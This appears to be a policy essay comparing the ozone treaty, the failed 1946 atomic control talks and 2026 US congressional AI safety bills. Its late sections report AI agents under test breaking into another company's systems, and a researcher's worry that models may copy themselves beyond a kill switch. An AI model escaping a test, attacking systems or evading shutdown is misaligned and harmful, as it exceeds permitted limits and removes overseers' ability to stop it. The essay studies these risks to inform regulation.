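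The companies had some substitutes and could expect more. The aerosol ban had already shown that spray cans could work without CFCs. For many other uses, the best available technology could not meet the 1987 targets, but a shrinking market for CFCs made research into alternatives profitable. Four months after the conference, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair in Washington for CFC substitutes. The telephone company AT&T soon announced that it could clean circuit boards with a substitute made from citrus fruit.

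American officials' cost-benefit estimates also favoured a treaty, since cheap changes to consumer goods could prevent a great many cancers. Benedick has warned that such calculations can mislead because they handle distant harms badly. In this case, they greatly overestimated the cost of replacing CFCs.

Governments also had to stop countries from staying outside the treaty and taking over the CFC trade. Under UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), members had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty's entry into force. They also agreed to list products containing those chemicals, such as refrigerators, and members that did not object to the list had to ban imports of those products from non-members. From 1993, members had to count exports to non-members as part of their own consumption. A country that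 stayed out would therefore lose customers and suppliers, and the loss would grow as more countries joined. A non-member that could show it was obeying the limits was eligible for an exemption.

Poorer countries had contributed little to the problem. An Indian diplomat told Benedick that it was a "rich man's problem" and needed a "rich man's solution". The treaty allowed developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year to delay the cuts by ten years. Its members later set up a fund to help these countries change technologies.

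### A treaty designed to be tightened

Members first had to calculate how much damage their chemicals could do. They multiplied the weight of each chemical by its "ozone depleting potential", which was 1.0 for CFC-11 and 0.8 for CFC-113. A country that used 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and 500 tonnes of CFC-113 in 1986 therefore had a consumption level of 1,400. To halve that level, it had to get down to 700, but it could choose which chemical to cut. The potentials were provisional, and the negotiators limited one of the halons even though they had listed its potential as "to be determined".

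Members had to hold their use of CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it by 20% from mid-1993 and by 50% from mid-1998. The last cut would take effect unless members voted to cancel it by a two-thirds majority that also represented two-thirds of consumption.

The members also agreed to have experts review the evidence in 1990 and at least every four years after that. If the reviews justified it, the members could change the size and timing of the cuts. They would try to reach consensus, but if they failed, a two-thirds majority representing at least half of consumption could make a decision that bound every member. *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (2023) calls this approach "start and strengthen".

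They used these powers at the first opportunity. They adopted deeper cuts in London on 29 June 1990, based on the expert reviews, and the cuts took effect the following March, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). At the same meeting they agreed to phase out CFCs. Benedick reports that the list of controlled chemicals eventually grew from eight to more than 90.

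Governments agreed to halve CFC use while the cause of the ozone hole was still in dispute, but they agreed to end it only after the panel had settled the question. Better evidence clearly mattered to how far they were willing to go.

### The hole, the industry and the diplomats

Historians disagree about why governments acted, though they agree on the dates. Earth Magazine's *Benchmarks* gives the most familiar explanation, that international regulation made little progress until scientists discovered the ozone hole. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* likewise credits the discovery with moving governments from research to controls.

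Benedick, by contrast, maintained that the negotiators deliberately left the ozone hole out of their discussions, because a treaty that relied on it might have collapsed if the hole had turned out to have a natural cause. Edward Parson, who has written a history of the negotiations, found that all the records are consistent with Benedick's account.

The hole was left off the agenda, but people still had it in mind. Robert Watson, the NASA scientist who led the international ozone assessment, showed delegates colour satellite maps of it, and television stations in several countries broadcast animated versions. One delegate later compared the maps to evidence that a judge strikes from the record after the jury has heard it. The hole probably made controls harder to oppose, but it can't have started the process, because governments had planned the 1987 conference two months before the British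 team published its discovery.

Other historians emphasise commercial interests. American companies had already lost the aerosol market, had experience with substitutes and faced possible further regulation at home. A treaty would at least impose the same limits on their European competitors. Benedick says the American companies also recognised the growing scientific consensus, and both considerations could have influenced them.

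The Foreign Service Journal (2010) gives more credit to diplomacy. It describes a workshop in Leesburg, Virginia, where Benedick helped persuade sceptical industry representatives that the threat was real. The American government also took the commercial side of the treaty seriously. In an oral history published by ADST, an archive of interviews with diplomats, an official from the US trade office recalls being responsible for the articles on control measures, trade and developing countries. Diplomats may overstate their own influence, and Benedick is the main source for claims about his own success.

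The contrast between America and Europe is more informative than any of these accounts. In 1986 the American government wanted strong controls and European governments resisted them. Both had access to the same science, so uncertainty about the ozone layer can't explain the difference. Europe's producers wanted to protect their market share, and Benedick says that some governments used uncertainty as an excuse for delay. Without it they would have needed another excuse, which was much harder to find after March 1988.

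### How AI compares

A few developers make the most capable AI models, much as a few chemical companies made most CFCs. But *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that AI involves more diverse actors, moves faster and affects competition more immediately than the ozone problem did. Closing a CFC factory reduced the supply, because every tonne had to be manufactured, but closing an AI laboratory wouldn't remove the models that people had already downloaded.

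Advanced AI has substitutes for some purposes. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes that a single international body should do the most advanced AI research while everyone else observes a moratorium. It cites the switch from CFCs to safer chemicals as a precedent and expects most AI development to continue unhindered. A hospital that wants to analyse X-rays may be satisfied with a specialised system. But refrigerator buyers didn't care which gas was inside, whereas companies trying to build AGI want the generality that makes it dangerous. Substitutes can also create new problems, and some replacements for CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases.

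Restraint would probably require far greater sacrifices with AI than it did with CFCs. Controls on CFCs affected billions of dollars of investment and hundreds of thousands of jobs, but nobody expected a lead in producing refrigerants to bring world dominance. A state that gives up AGI may fear that a rival will use it to gain a military advantage. Limits could also increase the risk of monopoly. A cap on AI training, for example, could protect whichever developer was ahead when it took effect, whereas the Montreal Protocol rewarded any company that invented a good substitute, including newcomers.

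Governments can measure the computing power used to train a model, roughly as they measured tonnes of CFCs, but it is harder to estimate the danger from that figure. A tonne of CFC-11 does the same damage whoever releases it, and chemists can estimate that damage in advance. Two models trained with the same amount of computing power, however, can have very different abilities. Independent scientists could also check the ozone layer from balloons, aircraft and satellites, while AI has no equivalent that outsiders can observe.

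The ozone treaty's method of revision is the easiest part to copy. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes framework conventions, in which governments first accept loosely defined duties and later add the details in protocols, as they did in Vienna and Montreal. It cites a proposal for a convention on global AI challenges with nine possible protocols. Such a convention could include the ozone treaty's rule that stricter limits take effect unless a large majority objects. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act would let officials loosen its computing threshold but not tighten it.

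An AI treaty would need to adjust its limits much faster than the Montreal Protocol did. Members of the Protocol had to receive a proposed adjustment six months before they voted on it, and it normally took effect six months after they were notified of the result. The process took about a year, not counting the expert review, and the abilities of AI agents can change a great deal in that time. Members of an AI treaty could shorten the process by agreeing in advance which test results would trigger stricter limits.

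Starting with weak rules and strengthening them later also depends on being able to correct mistakes. In 1987, scientists had underestimated the loss of ozone, but governments still had time to respond because the damage built up over decades. They would probably also have time to respond to an accumulative AI catastrophe. In a sudden loss of control, however, evidence that the first limits were too weak might come too late for anyone to tighten them.

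## The atomic bomb: failed international control, 1945 to 1949

On 6 and 9 August 1945, American aircraft dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and people everywhere soon knew what a single bomb could do to a city. Nobody has seen AI do anything comparable. If the lack of a demonstration is why governments neglect the danger from AI, they should have found the bomb much easier to control.

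Governments acted quickly at first. In January 1946 the United Nations General Assembly voted without dissent to create an Atomic Energy Commission and asked it to propose ways of removing atomic weapons from national armaments. By the end of the year the commission was deadlocked, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb.

### What Hiroshima left open

Hiroshima showed how an atomic bomb could cause harm and roughly how much, but not whether atomic weapons threatened humanity as a whole. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) puts the American stock at the end of 1946 at around seven bombs, far too few to end civilisation. People who warned that atomic war might do so were predicting what governments would build later. They were right to expect huge arsenals. By 1959 there were more than 10,000 atomic and hydrogen bombs.

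Officials disagreed about how much the atomic bomb would change. The US army expected it to help slow a Soviet advance without transforming war, while the air force came to think it could deliver a decisive blow. Winston Churchill hoped it would restrain the Soviet Union, and others thought it had made war suicidal.

People who expected great harm didn't necessarily favour restraint. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project to build the bomb during the war, shocked a public hearing in 1945 by saying that an atomic war would "only" cause 40 million American casualties. A few months later, he told Congress that the United States needed either an enforceable world agreement to outlaw atomic weapons or exclusive supremacy in them for itself and its allies.

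In September 1945, about 70% of Americans didn't want to share the secret of the bomb, and 90% thought their country couldn't keep it for long, so at least 60% must have held both views. A month later, 67% liked the idea that the major countries should agree never to use atomic bombs, but only 17% supported international control through the UN Security Council. The questions differed, but the goal seems to have been much more popular than this specific means of achieving it.

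### How long the monopoly would last

In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, advised the Secretary of War that other countries could catch up within four years. Groves's estimates varied, but from November 1945 he usually said twenty years. The first Soviet test came four years and six weeks after the first American one.

Groves supported his forecast by pointing to the enormous cost of the Manhattan Project, and war had devastated the Soviet economy. He was also trying to buy up the world's uranium, and in December 1945 he claimed that an Anglo-American trust controlled 97% of world output. Because he kept this effort secret, people who doubted his forecast couldn't examine one of the main reasons for it. Secrecy rules had already stifled Bush and Conant when they tried to dispute his view during the war.

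In October 1945, President Harry Truman stated the principle that no nation can long maintain a monopoly of atomic weapons, according to *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress (Wu, 1972). By early 1946, Zaidi and Dafoe report, Groves had persuaded Truman that the American monopoly would last a long time.

Intelligence analysts expected the Soviet bomb sooner than Groves did, but still later than it actually came. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces how their estimates changed.

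| Date of estimate | Who made it | First Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| September 1944 | Bush and Conant | Possible within four years |
| From November 1945 | Groves | Usually twenty years away |
| October 1946 | CIA analysts | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | CIA analysts | Doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| July 1948 | CIA analysts | Most probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |
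| 24 August 1949 | CIA analysts | Most probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after the last of these estimates. Burr (2009) notes, in a collection of declassified documents, that the analysts repeated the mid-1953 date on 20 September, three weeks after the test. Truman announced the explosion on 23 September.

The version of the analysts' estimate sent to Truman in July 1948, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, acknowledged that it was still impossible to determine the project's exact status. But the analysts relied on pre-war geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union was short of good uranium, and they based their timetable on the American programme.

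The analysts also had evidence suggesting that their estimate of Soviet uranium reserves was too low. In 1947 a source inside a factory in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that it was shipping 30 tons a month of very pure calcium, which chemists could use to extract uranium metal from ore. The United States produced only 3 to 5 tons of such calcium a year. The shipments implied that the Soviets could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, far more than the estimated reserves allowed, but the analysts continued to trust their estimate. By Burr's account, information from spies also saved the Soviet programme a year or two.

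The CIA's mistake can't explain why the talks failed, because in October 1946 its analysts expected a Soviet bomb within four to seven years, soon enough to make a treaty worth having. Groves's estimate of twenty years mattered more. A government that expected its monopoly to last until 1965 had much more to lose by signing a treaty than one that expected it to end in 1949. It would give up two decades of advantage in return for protection it wouldn't need until then. Bernard Baruch, the chief American negotiator, and his advisers believed the United States would stay dominant in atomic weapons for decades without a deal, so they preferred no deal to further concessions.

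A forecast that the Soviet Union would soon have a bomb wouldn't necessarily have produced a treaty either. Someone who expects a rival to catch up soon may want to negotiate, but may also want to build faster or attack first.

### From Acheson and Lilienthal to Baruch

In early 1946 Dean Acheson of the State Department led a committee on how to control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, head of a large public power company, led its technical advisers. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer taught the others how the bomb worked and drafted much of their report, which came out in March.

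The first steps in making power station fuel and bomb material are the same, so an inspector who visits a uranium plant can't tell what its owners intend. The Acheson–Lilienthal report therefore proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should own all uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Inspectors would not have to judge a plant's purpose, because any country running such a plant would be in violation.

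The authority would spread its plants among countries so that no single state would get them all if the arrangement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory. National power stations would run on "denatured" uranium, which Oppenheimer thought nobody could turn into a bomb. He was wrong, so the report's line between safe and dangerous activities was partly based on a technical mistake.

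Truman chose Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present a plan to the commission, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch didn't want to be a "messenger boy" for the report and made important changes to it. On 14 June 1946 he told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick [the living] and the dead". Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a very different proposal.

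| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | International ownership of mines and dangerous plants | International control of dangerous plants, with mining and refining left to private companies | A treaty ban, with a committee to work out how to check compliance |
| Order | The United States hands over its bombs and plants in stages | A survey of Soviet resources comes early, and the American bombs go last | States destroy all bombs within three months of the ban, before a control system exists |
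| Punishment | Little detail | "Immediate, swift, and sure", with no veto | National laws, with the Security Council veto intact |

### Inspection, the veto and who would go first

The United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted to abolish atomic weapons, but they disagreed about what each would have to reveal, give up and accept in the process.

Inspection would have threatened the Soviet government far more than the American one. The United States had already published a technical account of its bomb programme and the industry behind it, whereas the Soviet Union kept its plants secret and under the control of its interior ministry. Foreign owners and inspectors would have learned where those plants were, and American bombers could have used that information in a war. Gromyko accepted control in principle but said little about its form. The historian Joseph Nogee, whom Wu quotes,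 called Soviet statements on this point "deliberately vague". The vagueness was partly a result of the conflict, since a precise Soviet plan would have had to specify which places inspectors could enter.

The order of the steps mattered because either side could walk out halfway, and each government had proposed the order that would leave it safer if the other cheated. Under Baruch's plan, if the talks collapsed after the first stage, the Soviets would have revealed their uranium while the Americans still had their bombs, which Zaidi and Dafoe describe as a hidden American veto. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs while the Soviet programme could continue in secret.

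The argument over the veto got more attention than it deserved. Baruch insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to block the punishment of a violator, and Gromyko called this an attack on the United Nations. The only way to punish a great power for building atomic bombs was to threaten war, and countries could go to war without a Security Council vote. Baruch could therefore have conceded the point without giving up much, and his refusal suggests that he wasn't trying very hard to reach a deal.

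The technical facts caused less trouble. That autumn, the commission's scientific committee reported finding no reason to think effective control was technologically unfeasible. The Soviet member called the findings "hypothetical and conditional" because most of the information came from the United States.

At the end of December the commission approved a report based largely on the American proposals, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The American side had won a majority without reaching an agreement, and the vote showed the Soviet government how often it could expect to lose without a veto. The talks continued until November 1949. By then the Soviet Union had vetoed the commission's reports in the Security Council, and the General Assembly had endorsed the majority plan in a non-binding vote of 40 to 6.

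### Rivalry and the threat to all humanity

The political scientist Nathan Sears offered a general explanation for such failures. Scholars say that leaders "securitise" an issue when they present it as a threat to survival and persuade their audience to accept extraordinary measures. The threat is usually to a state, but in macrosecuritisation it is to something larger, such as all of humanity. Macrosecuritisation fails when someone with authority warns of a threat to humanity and proposes a way out, but governments don't do enough to remove the danger.

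Sears argued that agreement or rivalry among the great powers largely decides the outcome, because no world government can act for humanity. Each power hears two competing accounts of the same danger. In one the weapon threatens everybody, which favours restraint, and in the other a rival's weapon threatens the nation, which favours building more. Three things help determine which account prevails:

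- how stable the balance of power is
- what influential groups within each country want
- what leaders believe about the threat

Conditions in 1946 were unfavourable to international control. Europe's borders and alliances were unsettled. Groves had more influence than the scientists who wanted international control. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) concludes that Truman was only half persuaded that the bomb called for extraordinary measures, and that Stalin apparently never considered the idea.

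The theory can become circular, because agreement among the great powers is so close to the result it is supposed to explain. The three conditions are more informative, and the last of them leaves room for ambiguity, because leaders' beliefs depend partly on how clear the danger is. Scholars also dispute what counts as success. Sears treated the limits on the spread of nuclear weapons as at least a partial success, whereas Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, conclude that every attempt to macrosecuritise nuclear weapons or climate change has failed so far. They connect the failures with how people place threats in time, since calling a danger existential implies that humanity's time may run out.

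### Would a clearer danger have been enough?

Oppenheimer understood the bomb as well as anyone and had helped write the most ambitious plan for controlling it, and the scientists around him expected the Soviets to catch up within a few years. Even so, by the middle of 1947 he too had given up. He asked Baruch's successor to withdraw from the talks because he no longer thought the Soviet Union would negotiate in good faith.

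The Soviet test of 1949 ended the argument about how long the American monopoly would last. If that uncertainty had been the main obstacle to international control, the American government would probably have returned with a better offer. Instead, it drew up plans for massive military spending, and in November 1952 it tested a hydrogen bomb. But by 1949 relations with the Soviet Union were much worse and the United States had more than 100 bombs, so the same knowledge might have had a different effect in early 1946.

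The available Soviet evidence suggests the same. Stalin had decided in 1945 to push for a bomb, and neither the Soviet Union nor the United States slowed its programme during the talks. But historians still know less about Soviet decisions than American ones, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn against drawing firm conclusions from a single case. They think the talks failed for several reasons, any one of which would have been enough.

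This evidence suggests that rivalry explains the failure better than ambiguity does. Ambiguity probably made it worse, because American officials who expected to keep their monopoly on the bomb for a long time could demand a lot and leave the talks without much worry. The ozone negotiators had rivals too, but a country that gave up CFCs didn't have to fear that another would use them to destroy its cities.

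### How the bomb became permanent

Early disagreement may have made the bomb harder to control later. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* applies the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that a technology is easiest to control before people understand its harm, and that by the time they do, too much depends on it. An agreement in 1946 would have required disposing of a handful of bombs, but a decade later it would have required dismantling air forces, factories, alliances and war plans.

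Another reason nuclear weapons have lasted, according to the article, is that many people believe they make major wars rarer, though far worse when they happen. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year, to take an illustrative figure, a president would face a risk of about 4% over a four-year term, which may seem acceptable if the weapons also prevent ordinary wars. Over a century, the risk would be about 63%. Each government gets most of the benefit and leaves much of the risk to its successors.

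Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, adds that nuclear weapons have become part of how nuclear powers see themselves, which makes those states reluctant to disarm even when the danger is plain. Lock-in better explains why states kept the bomb than why the 1946 talks failed. Because of lock-in, a government that waits for agreement on a danger may find that the technology has become too useful to give up.

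### National security and AI

Sears studied AI as a later case of the same problem. Sears had already argued in *Existential Security* (2020) that treating threats to humanity as national security matters could make them worse. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, framed AI this way in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, writing that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win".

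An American pause looks like surrender if the main danger is that China gets superintelligence first, but if the main danger is the technology itself, pauses by China and America protect both countries. A national-security framing also brings secrecy, which lets officials make claims based on evidence nobody else may see, as Groves did. An overconfident official could now claim that his country's lead in AI will last, removing much of the reason to negotiate before that lead becomes a monopoly.

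Supporters of the framing can reply that nothing else persuades governments to act. The United States spent nearly $2 billion on the Manhattan Project because it feared losing a war, and no government has spent a similar amount to protect humanity in general. Zaidi and Dafoe found that "realists", who think mainly in terms of power and national interest, were a minority among the influential supporters of atomic control but were especially important because they held senior posts. Cold War governments also agreed to limits on nuclear weapons in Moscow in 1972 while still putting their own security first.

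The record only partly supports this reply. The realists of 1946 abandoned international control as soon as it became difficult, and the Moscow agreements came after 23 years of competition and limited the arsenals without abolishing them. National security concerns can lead a government to take AI seriously, but it may respond by racing to develop it. These concerns favour restraint when leaders believe they would lose the race or that even the winner would not survive. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on the first belief when they argue that the threat of sabotage would deter a bid for dominance.

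Appeals to humanity also have critics. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) ask whether Sears's approach would safeguard humanity or globalise power. The Atomic Development Authority would have prevented national monopolies by creating an international one, a drawback it would have shared with a single supervised AGI project.

AI would be harder to control than the bomb in several ways. Zaidi and Dafoe note that private companies lead its development, businesses already use it widely, and governments can check each other's nuclear activities more easily than their AI work. AI may therefore already be closer to lock-in than the bomb was in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe also saw some advantages in 2021, including that today's great powers know more about one another and share more interests than the United States and the Soviet Union did.

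Governments would probably quarrel again over who should go first. An AI treaty that required one country to open its data centres before the other stopped training would repeat the problem with Baruch's stages. Governments could begin with steps that neither side would regret if the talks collapsed, such as telling each other about serious accidents. These would be easier to agree on because both sides could keep building.

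## The United States Congress in the second half of 2026

Between July and early December 2026, members of Congress wrote several bills to prevent AI catastrophes, but none became law. During the same months, AI agents attacked real computer systems, and employees of a leading developer warned publicly of human extinction. Parts of the danger became more definite while Congress was debating it. This makes the period a test of whether vagueness was holding legislation back, but only a rough one, because Congress also faced an election, a reluctant president and heavy lobbying.

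### Bills that were older than the alarm

In July the public learned that AI agents under test had broken into another company's computer systems. By then, work on the main House bill was well under way. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a discussion draft on 4 June by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). (A law firm's overview, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), dates the act to June, probably because of the draft.)

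Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require companies to be able to shut down their models and would allow federal officials to order them to do so. Mother Jones reported late in the summer that the bill had not come to a vote in committee.

The July incident helped these bills less than one might expect of a focusing event. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Mother Jones that the prospects for a safety bill had improved over the summer, as policymakers learned how dangerous Anthropic's newest models could be in cyberattacks. But he thought the added urgency was still too weak to overcome partisan gridlock.

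Several of the responses dealt with hacking rather than catastrophe. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, planned an investigation and sent OpenAI 16 questions about the break-in. Crowell & Moring also list two bills, one by Hawley and a Democratic colleague, that would make developers and operators liable when AI agents hack someone. Liability gives a developer good reason to contain its agents, but it is little use against a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer or leave nobody to bring a lawsuit.

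The incident made the first step toward loss of control more concrete by showing that agents could get out of a test and do harm nobody had asked for. It didn't show that people couldn't stop them. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at Harvard, compared such incidents to animals escaping their cages but remaining inside the zoo. He worries that models may soon copy themselves to other servers, where a kill switch couldn't reach them.

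Casper also told Mother Jones that no AI company was publicly known to have run anything like a fire drill for an emergency shutdown. With little effort, officials could use a drill to learn how long a shutdown takes and which copies of a model it misses.

### A resignation with a date attached

In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation. He said the people building AI earnestly believed that it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His colleague Evan Hubinger publicly agreed and put the chance above 10% "within the next decade", according to The Indian Express.

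Coxon's date, the end of the decade, was about four years away, whereas Hubinger's probability covered ten years. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean a chance of about 4% by the end of 2030. But Hubinger may expect most of the risk to come early or late, so readers can't work out from his estimate how likely he thinks extinction is by Coxon's date. The median answer from researchers in AI Impacts' survey of December 2024 was also 10%, but for extinction or a similar disaster at any time in the future.

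Members of both parties responded within days. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, said Washington needed to wake up, and Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked the Speaker of the House for a special session on AI. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that only one bill had a viable chance of passing before 2027. Three senators wrote it: Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, and John Thune, the majority leader.

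LaCasse's article attributes that bill largely to Coxon's resignation. But Thune had already told Reuters in July that the bill would address "catastrophic risks", so the resignation can at most have sped it up.

In the experiment by Menon and Zhang, nearer dates generally didn't make people more worried about losing their jobs. Coxon's warning had a much more visible effect, but he was an insider who had quit his job partly over the danger, and the July break-in was recent news. The reaction therefore can't show how much the date itself mattered.

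Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for the industry to slow down, and other company heads agreed. Shares in AI companies fell worldwide on Monday 14 September, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The fall suggests that investors expected a slowdown to be expensive, which made the cost of slowing down more definite, but it isn't evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

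President Donald Trump said on 10 September that he had no concerns about AI leading to human extinction. He was instead concerned that America would be in "a very bad position" if it didn't win in AI, and he said it was ahead of China "by a pretty good period". Sears found the same two competing accounts of danger, a threat to everybody and a threat from a rival, in the history of the atomic bomb.

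### A duty to take reasonable precautions

The Senate negotiators considered a duty of care that would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing "catastrophic risks", Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reported on 11 September. The negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, and companies to be able to challenge the decision in federal court. Four days later Reuters added that the commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove it was taking reasonable precautions and could send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable".

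That gap didn't have to stop the bill, since California's legislature had passed SB 1047 with a similarly open standard of "unreasonable risk". A duty of care lets legislators agree on a principle and leaves a judge to decide later whether, say, a developer that skipped a test breached that duty. But until then, developers wouldn't know exactly what the duty required.

The senators also described the danger differently. Cruz spoke of "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", while Klobuchar spoke of "the greatest risks posed by AI models", which could include loss of control. Cruz's phrase doesn't clearly cover an AI system that escapes its developer and does something other than build a weapon, although such a case was closer to what had happened in July and to what had alarmed Coxon.

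Semafor's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) reported on 11 September that the parties disagreed over how far to go. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had raised her concerns publicly two days earlier. On 7 October she released her own outline, which covered "catastrophic risks and other AI harms". The outline relied on standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency whose guidance is usually voluntary, according to *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI* from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The institute welcomed that flexibility but regretted that the outline didn't address the differences between state laws.

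### The letter of 16 September

While the senators were negotiating, twenty organisations and five individuals told the Senate in a joint letter that the most advanced AI systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity" (ARI, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), one of the signatories, published the letter.

The signatories came to AI with different concerns. They included Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies and Common Sense Media, which campaigns about children's use of technology, also signed, as did two government reform groups, Common Cause and Issue One.

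They agreed on three demands:

- The government, rather than AI companies, should set binding safety standards.
- Independent evaluation of advanced models and their development should be mandatory.
- Federal law should be a minimum that states may exceed.

They gave no date or probability, and no number of deaths that would make a risk catastrophic. They didn't say which agency should write the standards, what the standards should require, or which models they should cover. They also took no position on pausing development, which Senator Bernie Sanders wanted.

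The letter's broad wording about the danger probably helped bring these groups together. A consumer organisation can agree that the risks are catastrophic without endorsing a 10% chance of extinction. The letter was much more specific about the remedy than the 2023 extinction statement, which proposed none. No AI company signed the letter, whereas the heads of three leading laboratories had signed the extinction statement. This fits the explanation based on interests, though the organisers may simply not have invited companies.

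The coalition's third demand also conflicted with the Senate draft, which would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. The coalition's members had agreed on the danger, but this didn't bring them closer to the negotiators on who should regulate it. The talks stalled within two weeks. The letter was one influence among many, so the outcome is poor evidence of whether it helped or hurt.

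By this point Congress had heard several descriptions of the danger, each with different gaps.

| Source | Pathway | Amount of harm | Timing | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The July break-in | AI agents get out of a test and attack other systems | Far below a catastrophe | Already happened | Not applicable |
| Coxon | A race to build self-improving AI | Human extinction | By the end of the decade | "Could" |
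| Hubinger | Not specified | Human extinction | Within ten years | Above 10% |
| Cruz, on the Senate bill | Biological or nuclear threats | "Catastrophic" | Not specified | Not specified |
| The coalition | Mainly AI that escapes oversight | "Catastrophic and plausibly existential" | Not specified | "Substantial" |

### The standstill and the accord

Everett and Gold (2026) reported on 29 September, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the talks had stopped and that no committee would act before the November election. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz said. A committee could now amend and vote on the bill only in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress.

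The same day, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord at the White House. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) lists the six as Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord left room for future regulation but consisted largely of voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. Signing it was easier than agreeing on a bill, partly because there is no penalty for breaking a voluntary promise, so nobody has to define exactly what would count as a breach.

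AI was also on the agenda when President Xi Jinping visited Washington on 24 September. Axios reported afterwards that the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Such a dialogue could eventually weaken the argument that an American slowdown would let China take the lead, but the agreement did not give Congress an agreed limit to write into law.

The Senate bill had another setback in the autumn. The senators were close to proposing it when disagreements with Anthropic put the deal on hold, according to a Punchbowl News report based on unnamed sources and relayed by Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*. Anthropic wanted the bill to require public disclosures about the risks of AI systems. Although the company had called for a slower pace, it objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions.

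### What blocked legislation

People who wanted a federal AI bill disagreed about whether it should override state laws. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The FRONTIER Act proposed a narrower override that would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

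Technology companies want one set of rules for the whole country. Their trade group CCIA has estimated that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. Supporters of state laws fear exchanging them for something weaker. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected to a three-year override because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

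States meanwhile passed their own laws. Illinois adopted a law in July that will require outside audits from 2028, and California enacted two laws in September on audits and independent safety assessments. State legislators knew no more than Congress did about when or how an AI catastrophe might happen, which is fairly strong evidence that uncertainty alone doesn't prevent legislation. However, these laws mostly require companies to disclose information and check their AI systems rather than stop developing them.

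Committee rivalry is mainly a problem for the next Congress. In the House, Lieu and his fellow Democrat Bill Foster wanted a select committee on AI with the power to compel testimony. Some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdictions, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee for the Senate, and Cruz replied that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense", WFTV reports.

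These disputes are harder to settle because the subject is so broad. A bioweapon, a cyberattack and a chip sale to China fall under different committees. A narrower definition of the danger could place a bill clearly under one committee, but it would leave out the dangers that other committees were working on.

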